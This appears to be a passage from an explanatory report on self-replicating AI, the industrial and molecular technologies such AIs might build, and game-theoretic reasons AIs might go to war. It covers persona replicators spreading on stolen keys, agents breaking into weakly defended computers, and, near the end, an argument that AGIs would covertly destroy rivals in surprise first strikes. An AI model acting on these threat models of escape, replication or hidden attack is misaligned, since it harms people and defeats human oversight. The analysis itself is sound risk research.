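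In the remaining method, the model's program copied the weights directly and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for skill at a simple game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. The models' average score rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but in twelve, a mutation disabled the instruction that caused mutations, and every copy from then on was perfect. Living things cannot eliminate mutations entirely, because perfect copying would take too many resources. When Hintze tried to keep mutations from stopping by preventing identical offspring from reproducing, all 80 new populations died out.

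Hintze concludes that evolution in such lineages may limit itself. Selection can't act on a population of perfect copies, and a large model that copies its own weights file makes perfect copies from the start. But an AI agent also inherits its prompt and memory, which can vary even if its weights don't. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, for example, copies left notes for one another. A lineage could also fine-tune each copy on data that it passes down and alters. Hintze regards this as the most plausible remaining way for large models to evolve, but did not test it.

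### Parasites in Tierra

Hintze's replicators could not interfere with one another because a sandbox kept them out of each other's files. The ecologist Thomas Ray had allowed such contact in Tierra, a simulated computer from around 1990. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Tierra added random errors and deleted old or faulty programs when memory ran short.

Parasites soon appeared. They were little more than half as long as the original because they had lost the instructions for copying, and they used their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Some hosts then became resistant. Later, hyperparasites appeared that took the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. After them came cheats, which exploited programs that relied on one another to reproduce.

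None of these programs had intelligence or intentions, and Ray had not designed them to exploit each other. Memory and processing time were scarce, and the programs could run each other's code. Much like Ray's parasites, a persona replicator that spreads without weights and runs on a stolen key would leave out the part of itself that needs the most resources and use somebody else's.

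## What technologies such AIs might create

Copies of an AI can spread only to computers that already exist. AI systems that could run mines, factories and laboratories could build more computers, along with new weapons and new defences. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular assembler, a self-copying space probe or an industry that copies itself without human workers. The evidence about these technologies comes from physics, economic data and a few early experiments.

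### Factories that build more factories

Today the supply of human workers limits how many factories can run. Robots that could do all the physical work would remove this limit, because factories could make more of them. A self-replicating industry would be a group of mines, power stations, factories and robots that together could produce everything needed to build another such group. No single machine would have to copy itself, as in von Neumann's design.

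If output has a constant doubling time T, then after a time t it is 2^(t/T) times its starting level. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. It took about a thousand years to double in the farming era.

An industry that starts with 1,000 robots and doubles every year has 8,000 after three years. If it doubles every month, it has about 69 trillion. At 60 kilograms each, those robots would weigh about 2,000 times as much as all the steel the world makes in a year, so a shortage of something would end the growth long before then. The doubling time also determines how far a delay sets a rival back. A rival that starts three months late always has 84% as much industry as the leader if both double every year, but only an eighth as much if both double every month.

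In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages that could shorten the doubling time. First, AI directs human workers, which raises output before there are many robots. Then robots replace the workers. Finally, very small machines build things from the molecular scale up.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates the speed of the robot stage from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, which needs $1 of equipment for every $1 of yearly output and uses up 30 cents of that output on materials and repairs. It can turn the other 70 cents into new equipment, so it grows at 70% a year and doubles in about a year. If its owners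 consume 60 of those 70 cents, it grows at 10% a year and takes seven years to double.

Binder does the calculation for 402 American industries, using 2017 tables, and finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces.

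Binder assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to replace workers. Given that assumption, the tables are good evidence that one-year doublings are possible, because they describe production methods that exist. They are not evidence that one-month doublings are possible. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, so physics doesn't rule out very fast growth, but no known industrial machinery doubles nearly that fast.

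### What could slow an industrial explosion

The early years would be slower than Binder's headline figure, because hardly any suitable robots exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable gear went into humanoids, the supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

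Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots, which would matter more after the first few waves. Binder's model of the transition is similarly gradual. Total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

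Raw materials look like a weaker constraint. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so Binder calculates that even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

Binder also finds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate. But a shortage of chips could still cause long delays. Chipmakers work in nanometres and need clean rooms, while makers of precision gears work to tolerances of micrometres without them. An industry that expanded its gear factories faster than its chip factories would end up with more robots than it had chips to control.

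Many economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, and replies that this essentially assumes AI will not improve. Another objection is that some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This requires the freed workers to learn the remaining task, which may be hard if it is something like repairing chipmaking equipment.

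Self-replicating industry would help both attackers and defenders, but the side that started first would have a large advantage. If production doubled every year, a two-year head start would give that side four times the production of its rival.

### Machines that build with molecules

In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building objects by mechanically guiding reactive molecules to exact positions, where they would bond. He later called a machine that could do this an assembler. An assembler that could make almost any stable structure could also make another assembler.

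Molecular machines would be fast as well as precise. If an arm is a million times shorter but its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. Drexler concluded that a factory with parts that small could produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. Cells show that molecular machines can build things, since their ribosomes assemble proteins from smaller molecules.

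Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought such assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control each atom. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space around a reaction, and they would stick to what they held. Drexler replied that an assembler would not need fingers. It would position a whole molecule, whose own bonds would hold its atoms together.

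Smalley then made a better objection, that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Enzymes get the right one by surrounding the molecules and guiding them, but they need water, and he said nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that machines could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right position. Smalley suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

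Only experiments could show how many technologies such AIs could create. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that Drexler's arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported building carbon structures on silicon a pair of atoms at a time, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Working at 4 kelvin (−269°C), they removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to create a reactive spot, lined it up with a molecule that held a pair of carbon atoms, and brought the two together in steps smaller than half the length of the pair. The carbon bonded to the silicon and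 stayed there when they pulled the rest of the molecule away. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and in other runs added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

The success rate was between 84% and 97%, depending on the step. This goes against Smalley's claim that such precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid. But the list of reactions is still short, and the error rate is far too high for building a complex machine. The chance of completing all four steps of the longest sequence without a mistake was about 70%. One of Drexler's designs for a molecular arm has 4 million atoms. At two atoms a step, building it would take 2 million steps, and even an error rate of one in 2 million would leave a 37% chance of a perfect arm.

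### The heat from runaway replicators

Drexler also warned that self-copying molecular machines might escape and turn living matter into more of themselves, a scenario known as "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that a minimal replicator of about 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that if such replicators started out spread evenly around the world and nothing slowed them down, they could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

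Waste heat would slow it down. Breaking up and rebuilding molecules releases energy, which Freitas puts at about 100 million joules per kilogram for foreseeable designs. The biosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. At 4°C warmer it could shed roughly another 10¹⁶ watts. Dividing the energy by this rate gives

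5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more and so be easier to detect. If they worked fast enough to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would still take about 12 days.

The calculated speed limit depends heavily on how much energy the replicators dissipate as heat. Drexler thought that dissipation a thousand times lower was theoretically possible, which would reduce those 12 days to about 1,000 seconds, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. A small population also produces little heat, so heat does little to slow growth at first. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to limit growth only after the replicators have consumed 0.001% of the biosphere, with about 17 doublings left. Those last doublings take around seven months, which helps only if defenders have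 something ready to deploy.

Freitas considers an accidental outbreak of replicators very unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate design. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that Drexler's later work favours desktop factories over free-roaming replicators. A factory that depends on special raw materials can't spread through a forest, because it wouldn't find them there.

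*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that effective defences are feasible but would take a lot of work, and that a research ban would mostly hold back the people who might build those defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a global shield of defensive nanomachines could itself endanger living things. Molecular manufacturing would probably favour attackers until effective defences existed, since an attacker needs only one successful release while defenders have to watch everywhere.

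### New forms of life

Biology already has machines that copy themselves, so AI systems could modify those instead of inventing new ones. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported the first working viruses whose complete genomes an AI had designed. Their model, Evo, had learned patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and could one day help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people and animals from its training data.

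People chose a well-studied virus as the starting point and made and tested the designs. The geneticist Craig Venter described the approach as a faster version of trial and error. The virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with several million for a typical bacterium, so designing a free-living organism would be far harder.

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), by Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard, describes clusters of about 3,000 cells from frog embryos that swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into piles. Piles that were large enough developed into new swimming clusters, which could gather cells in turn. Round clusters produced at most two generations. An AI program searched for better shapes in simulation and found one like a thick letter C, which produced up to four.

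Like von Neumann's machine, these clusters collect loose parts that somebody else has supplied. They die out when the supply stops, so they pose no obvious danger outside the dish. But they show that an AI can improve biological replication in a way its designers had not thought of, at least when a simulation is good enough to guide the search.

Mirror life could be much more dangerous. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could then spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.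 Some of these scientists had hoped to create mirror cells.

Mirror bacteria might starve, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and could be enough. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and thought the bacteria were at least ten years away. AI could shorten that time by speeding up the research.

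Dangerous organisms generally give attackers an advantage, because developing and distributing a treatment takes longer than releasing a microbe. But organisms cannot infect computers, so if AI systems used them in a war with each other, the victims would be people and other living things.

### Probes that copy themselves

A self-copying space probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build an industrial base from local materials, and launch more probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to send such probes to every reachable galaxy. They assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything found in nature and automate any task.

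"Eternity in Six Hours" uses a mass of 30 grams for the part of a space probe that does the copying, including its AI. The paper justifies this figure by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. It also gives a much more cautious upper limit of 500 tons, based on a 1980 design by Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself.

A fixed launcher would supply the initial speed, but the probe would have to carry fuel to slow down at its destination. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount. To lose a speed v, a probe needs a starting mass of

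m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ u),

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, c is the speed of light, and u measures how well the engine uses its fuel. For nuclear fusion, Armstrong and Sandberg take u to be 0.0843. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a probe of about 20 kilograms. From 80% of light speed it takes nearly 14 tons, and from 99% more than a billion tons. An antimatter engine would bring the last figure down to about 3 kilograms, but nobody knows how to build one.

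The total launch energy comes to about six hours of the Sun's output. Almost all sunlight misses the Earth, so the sunlight that reaches it would take about 1.5 million years to supply the same amount. Before launching, a civilisation would have to build self-replicating industry, take apart a planet for materials, and surround much of the Sun with solar collectors.

No spacecraft has reached even a thousandth of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg use what they call exploratory engineering, a method for judging what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They acknowledge that it is much harder to estimate when, or whether, anyone could build such machines. They also say the efficiency of the fission engine in one version of the probe may be their weakest assumption. If the engine were less efficient, the probe could stop only from much lower speeds.

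### Defending a settled star system

If probes can reach other stars, whoever settles there may have to defend the territory. In 2026 Rob Wiblin, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, set out an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that defenders would have the advantage in a war between galaxies. Lasers arrive without warning because they travel at the speed of light, but the attacker has to aim them using information that is millions of years old. Projectiles can steer, but defenders can see them coming and need only push them slightly off course. Invading ships have to slow down, which produces exhaust that defenders can detect.

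Slowing down also takes a lot of energy, as the figures for fusion probes show. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), invaders face the same problem because they cannot count on finding equipment at their destination to help them brake. Wiblin says the best defence is to spread out among many habitats that keep changing course.

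One objection is that the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge attacks. A ring of solar collectors around a star is a fixed target, and a civilisation that replaced it with scattered habitats would give up much efficiency for safety. An undiscovered weapon, such as one that could make a star explode, would also change the assessment.

The argument is weaker for neighbouring stars than for neighbouring galaxies. A projectile at 90% of light speed arrives later than the light from its launch by about 11% of the distance in light years. That gives well over 250,000 years of warning for a launch from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, but less than six months for one from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Dodging a laser still works at the shorter distance. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after emitting the light the attacker used to aim, it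 would be about 265,000 kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived 8.4 years later.

Long distances favour defenders, but within a single solar system light travels between planets in minutes or hours, so defenders lose much of this protection. The first AI systems to fight in space would probably be close neighbours, with their industry still in a few fixed places. Wiblin notes that humanity, on one planet with a predictable orbit, is about as exposed as a civilisation can be.

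### Inventions that need physical trials

By 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Inventing a molecular assembler or a fusion engine also requires building a physical device and testing whether it works.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested how far skill with software carries over to a physical task. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. On the four tasks that both teams finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the team with access to Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same tasks in under ten minutes without human help. It could also position the robot behind the ball and knock it, but it controlled the ball poorly, as the human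 teams' programs had, and could not get it back to the starting point.

The tasks Claude did so quickly were mainly programming, though they involved a robot. Moving the ball required it to notice small errors and correct them as they happened. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do this with more time and better supporting software, and a more experienced colleague of theirs did write a program that fetched the ball. The gap may therefore close soon, but operating equipment competently is only part of what invention requires.

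Simulation can replace some physical trials. It works well where scientists know the relevant laws and can calculate their consequences accurately, and less well where the outcome depends on small differences. In the carbon experiment by Cowie and colleagues, the pair of carbon atoms would stay on the silicon only if the pair's bond to the original molecule broke before its bond to the silicon. Calculations put the strengths of the two bonds within about 1% of each other, and only the experiment showed that the right one reliably broke. The experiment also produced one unwanted structure several times. The team has two possible explanations but cannot yet choose between them.

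Amdahl's law, which limits the gains from automating AI research, applies here too. If half the time needed for an invention goes on physical trials, instant thinking can at most double the speed. AI could get more out of each trial by choosing it well, and robots could run many at once. How much this helps depends on the technology. A laboratory can test hundreds of bacterial viruses in parallel and get results within days, whereas a full-size fusion engine takes years to build and each version depends on what engineers learned from the last. A probe that has to work after centuries in space is even harder to test, because engineers can use heat and radiation to speed up ageing only for the kinds of failure they already know about.

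## Why AI systems might fight when a deal would serve both better

A war between two AI systems would destroy some of the chips, power stations and factories they were fighting over. If they agreed in advance on a division close to what each could expect from the war, both would be better off, because they could also share what the fighting would have destroyed. Countries are in the same position, yet they still go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains what can keep even rational countries from making such a deal, and most of the analysis applies to any two parties that can both fight and bargain.

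### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a group of data centres worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

Now suppose they agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means that x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer the deal whenever

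p − cA < x < p + cB.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so there is always some room for a deal if fighting costs anything.

If p, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and the losses from fighting are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better for both than war. This holds even if A starts with only 0.3. A would then rather fight than keep that share, but B would rather give up a little more than 0.2 than fight. Fearon concludes that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides could not find a deal or could not rely on it. It isn't enough to say that one side expected to gain from fighting, or that no higher authority was there to stop it.

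The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war depends on how much they expect to lose by fighting, relative to the stakes. An AI that can restore itself from backups may lose little, and if the winner would control a vast amount of computing power for centuries, even heavy losses may look small. Either possibility narrows the range, so a smaller misjudgment could lead to war.

Fearon's result also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so that each would take half the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. But an AI that needed 90% of the world's computers to achieve its goal would have little use for half of them, and might prefer to risk a war.

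### Strength that a rival can't check

Suppose that A would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 0.4 chance if it is weak. A knows which it is, but B does not. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

A strong A can expect 0.7 from war, so it will accept 0.7 but nothing lower. A weak A will accept 0.3. B therefore has two sensible offers:

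- If B offers 0.7, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.3.
- If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7. A strong A fights, and B can expect only 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1.

Let q be the probability that A is strong. The low offer is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.7 − 0.6q to B on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below two thirds. B then makes the low offer, and war follows if A is strong. If A is equally likely to be strong or weak, they fight half the time, even though a deal that both would prefer to war exists in either case. The low offer was still B's best choice given what it knew.

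In this example, whether war breaks out depends on something B can't observe. *War Is in the Error Term* criticizes Fearon's approach on this basis, arguing that his conditions make war possible but don't guarantee it, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The criticism limits what the theory can predict, but the theory can still identify when war is more likely.

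A strong A can't convince B of its strength just by announcing it. A weak A would make the same announcement, because being taken for strong would raise its share from 0.3 to 0.7. German leaders dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster in July 1914 for much the same reason. A signal is convincing only if a weak party would not want to send it, and many such signals, like mobilising an army, themselves raise the risk of war. A record of honesty might help, but a party can build one and then depart from it. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, Claude mostly did what it had signalled at low stakes and often went further than it had signalled at higher ones.

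Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could have made its case by explaining its plan, but then the plan might not have worked. An AI that had found a secret flaw in its rival's servers would face the same problem, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as the AI demonstrated it.

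Private information is a less convincing explanation for long wars, because each side usually knows the other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that some wars begin as uncertainty falls. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Cases like this need an explanation that works even when neither side has secrets.

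### A rival that is about to grow stronger

Suppose the prize now produces an income of 1 in every period, and that both sides value income in the next period at 0.9 times income in this one. Owning the whole prize forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from the next period on its chance of winning will be only 0.2. War costs A 0.5, and the winner keeps the prize forever.

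If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5.

If A keeps the peace, it can receive at most the entire income of 1 in this period. From the next period on, B only has to give A enough to make war unattractive, which is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5. This is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 today. The best possible peace is therefore worth 2.35 to A, less than half of what it can expect from war.

Both sides would do better than war under a deal that gave A 0.6 of the income in every period. The deal would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, while war is worth 5.5 to A and, to B, 4 minus the cost of fighting. But once B is stronger, it will gain by cutting A's share, and A will no longer be able to do much about it. B can promise not to, but A has no reason to believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, and an attack meant to get ahead of such a shift in power is called a preventive war. Fearon stresses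 that A fears the peace it will have to accept later, and doesn't have to fear a later attack.

A smaller shift could also cause war. With the other numbers unchanged, A would attack if its chance were about to drop from 0.6 to anything below 0.55. But the shift has to be fast. If A's chance fell from 0.6 to 0.2 over ten periods, by 0.04 each time, B could prevent war by giving A 91% of the income at first and gradually less after that. Powell shows that in many kinds of commitment problem, as in this one, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the amount that peace would save.

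Copying could shift power very quickly. As a rough guide, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined computers. If A has 60 computers and B has 40, B needs 240 to cut A's chance from 0.6 to 0.2, or about 2.6 doublings. That would take 2.6 years in an industry that doubles every year, but less than two and a half hours at the pace in Palisade's simulator of self-replicating agents. The simulator assumes unlimited targets, so real growth would be slower. Still, two AIs could hardly negotiate and carry out a series of concessions if the balance changed that much in a few days.

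A successor could shift power even more abruptly. B's strength may hardly change while it trains one, then jump within hours of the training ending, because B can start running the new system on all the chips it already has. If A knows roughly when that will happen, it has a deadline for attacking.

The danger is greater if A doesn't know what B would do with its new strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts the work of Fearon and Powell to a country that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Only that country knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, so the rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing. Similarly, an AI with modest aims could provoke an attack if it couldn't convincingly show that its aims were modest.

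Most shifts in power have not led directly to war. Fearon thinks Germany was more willing to risk war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength, but that German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down. A rising power can limit its growth or share some of its new strength to avoid an attack. B could share its strength by giving A access to the successor, though A would have to trust a system that B had built.

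### Prizes that bring power, and prizes that can't be divided

A concession can shift power toward the side that receives it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which refused partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides seem to have wanted to avoid. Similarly, an AI that receives some of its rival's chips can use them to become stronger and then demand more.

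Fearon notes that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly shift the balance of power. Chips fit this condition poorly, because one side can hand them over a few at a time and see what happens. The weights of a powerful model fit it much better, because a rival either has a working copy or doesn't, and a copy is hard to take back.

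AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, part of a textbook on AI risk, also lists indivisible stakes among the factors that could make AI agents fight. Suppose only one side can have the prize, as with a throne. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that A wins 60% of the time. With the costs of war from the first example, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A, compared with 0.5 for war, and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.25. Powell concludes that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because whoever loses the lottery may decide to fight anyway.

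### Why greater capability might not prevent war

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's work to ask whether very capable AIs would still fight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) If each AI maximises its expected utility, as Clifton assumes, costly conflict has three main causes: private information that an AI can't or won't reveal, commitment problems, and miscoordination.

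Miscoordination happens when peaceful solutions are available but the two sides fail to settle on the same one. The worst version involves incompatible commitments. In the first example, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both. Suppose A programs itself to reject anything below 0.7, while B programs itself to keep at least 0.4. Either demand alone would leave room for a deal, but together they add up to 1.1. If each AI made its commitment without knowing about the other's, and neither can back down, they fight.

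Clifton also lists conflicts over something that can't be divided, when there is no way to hold a lottery for it. Two remaining cases seem implausible to Clifton. In one, two AIs both expect a bad outcome and so bring it about, even though they could have coordinated on a better one. In the other, an AI refuses to cooperate because it expects its rival to punish cooperation.

One might hope that more capable AIs would find ways around all this, for example by letting rivals inspect their code. Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fight:

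- The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to make trustworthy agreements.
- An AI that could build a more transparent successor might not dare to spend the time while its rivals were racing ahead.
- A very complex AI may be unable to prove how willing it is to fight, because the only way to find out might be to run long and expensive simulations of it.

The order in which abilities arrive is the most pressing of these concerns, because existing agents can already break into weakly defended computers, but nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights. The time pressure would matter most while several AIs were gaining power quickly, and might ease later. The limit on proof is more speculative, and Clifton illustrates it with civilisations of AIs in the far future.

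A better ability to make binding promises would not stop AIs from making incompatible ones, and in the example such promises are what keep the two sides from backing down. Clifton suggests that AIs could agree on a fallback procedure in case their demands clash, but they would need to agree on it before the clash.

Clifton's list covers only rational parties that each weigh their own gains and losses. Real agents also make mistakes, and an agent might start a fight in which the harm falls on somebody else. Fearon sets aside wars of that kind, in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer. A company's AI agent might create a similar problem if its instructions rewarded it for securing more computers but ignored the company's losses when a rival retaliated.

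### Goals that make war worth its cost

Sometimes no deal exists that both sides prefer to war, because at least one of them doesn't regard the war as costly. Clifton's extreme example is a purely spiteful AI, which wants its rival to do as badly as possible. Another is an AI so unforgiving that it would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than the settlement it wants.

Milder spite shrinks the bargaining range, and can eliminate it if both sides are spiteful. In the first example, A needed a share of at least 0.5. Suppose A now values each unit B loses as much as each unit A gains. A share x is worth x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 to A. War gives A 0.5 and B 0.25, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to A, and A will accept no less than 0.625. If B is equally spiteful, it will let A have at most 0.625, and no deal remains that both prefer to fighting.

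Clifton thinks that pure spite is unlikely, but that training could produce weaker forms. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain an advantage by giving up one point to make its opponent lose two, so a preference for such trades could spread. Developers could avoid this by scoring agents on their own results instead of how far they beat others. AIs might also learn aggressive habits from data about people.

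AIs can also lose little from a war even when neither is spiteful. In the bargaining range, cA and cB include only A's and B's own losses. An attack that cut off a city's electricity but left both AIs running would add nothing to cA or cB unless the AIs cared about the people there.

### What carries over from a war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that there is a significant chance of war between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people, because strategic bargaining hardly matters when one side can win with almost no losses. The same applies to two very unequal AIs. If A is certain to win, the most B can hope to get from a deal is cA, the damage it can do to A.

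Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems are hard to understand and can behave unexpectedly in new situations. These problems would also make it hard for two AIs to judge each other's chances. Some of Goldstein's other reasons depend on the differences between people and machines. For example, biological weapons harm people but not computers, and people may be overconfident because they assume AIs will always be docile.

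Goldstein also thinks that people and AIs may reason very differently from the same evidence. This is less of a problem for two AIs that share weights or come from the same family of models. Fearon assumes that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so similar AIs that shared all their data should largely agree about who would win. They would still have an incentive to hide some of it.

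Shifts in power could lead to war between two AIs, as they could between AIs and people. Goldstein expects AIs to keep gaining on people as developers use more data and computing power, with sudden jumps when new abilities emerge and perhaps extremely rapid gains when AIs improve themselves. But two AIs can both improve, and if they keep pace with each other, the balance between them stays the same and neither has a reason to attack early. The danger arises when one AI is about to pull ahead, because the other then has a reason to attack before that happens.

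Goldstein gives a limit on self-improvement and an off switch as examples of deals that would themselves shift power. Both examples apply directly to two AIs, A and B. If A let B keep a switch that could turn A off, A would have little power left to enforce the rest of the deal.

The explanation of how wars stay limited carries over least. Enemies often prefer a limited war to an all-out one, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In Goldstein's game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight all-out. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and its attacker gets 0.3. Countries have coordinated on restraint with the help of focal points, limits so obvious that both sides recognise them without negotiating, such as a coastline or a rule against using poison gas.

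People and AIs may have few focal points in common for agreeing limits on fighting, because AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians that people could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. Two AIs would be much more alike. Both would have data centres and backups, so each might leave the other's backups alone in the hope that the other would do the same. But the limits that seemed natural to two AIs might not protect people.

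### Whether AIs would have to strike first

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer A. Nobody claims that war between AGIs is nearly certain. According to the essay, the safest course for any AGI is to destroy its rivals in a single surprise attack before they can do the same. The attacker would wait until it could reach every backup, and people would see only an advanced AI that had mysteriously stopped working. Even if 99% of AGIs wanted to cooperate, one that attacked others would force the rest to attack first too.

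Fearon's analysis shows when an argument of this kind works. In the first example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. A will then hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.6, so no peaceful division is stable. In general, this happens when A's chance of winning is more than cA + cB higher if A strikes first than if B does. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, following Powell, that this works like a large and rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets its opponent gain the advantage of striking first.

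The argument depends on surprise being very valuable. The essay names backups as a difficulty. If an AI had 20 hidden backups and an attacker had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find them all only 36% of the time. Any surviving copy could hit back. The essay says the attacker would delay until it was certain of success, but that might take a very long time, and the essay also says an AGI cannot safely wait.

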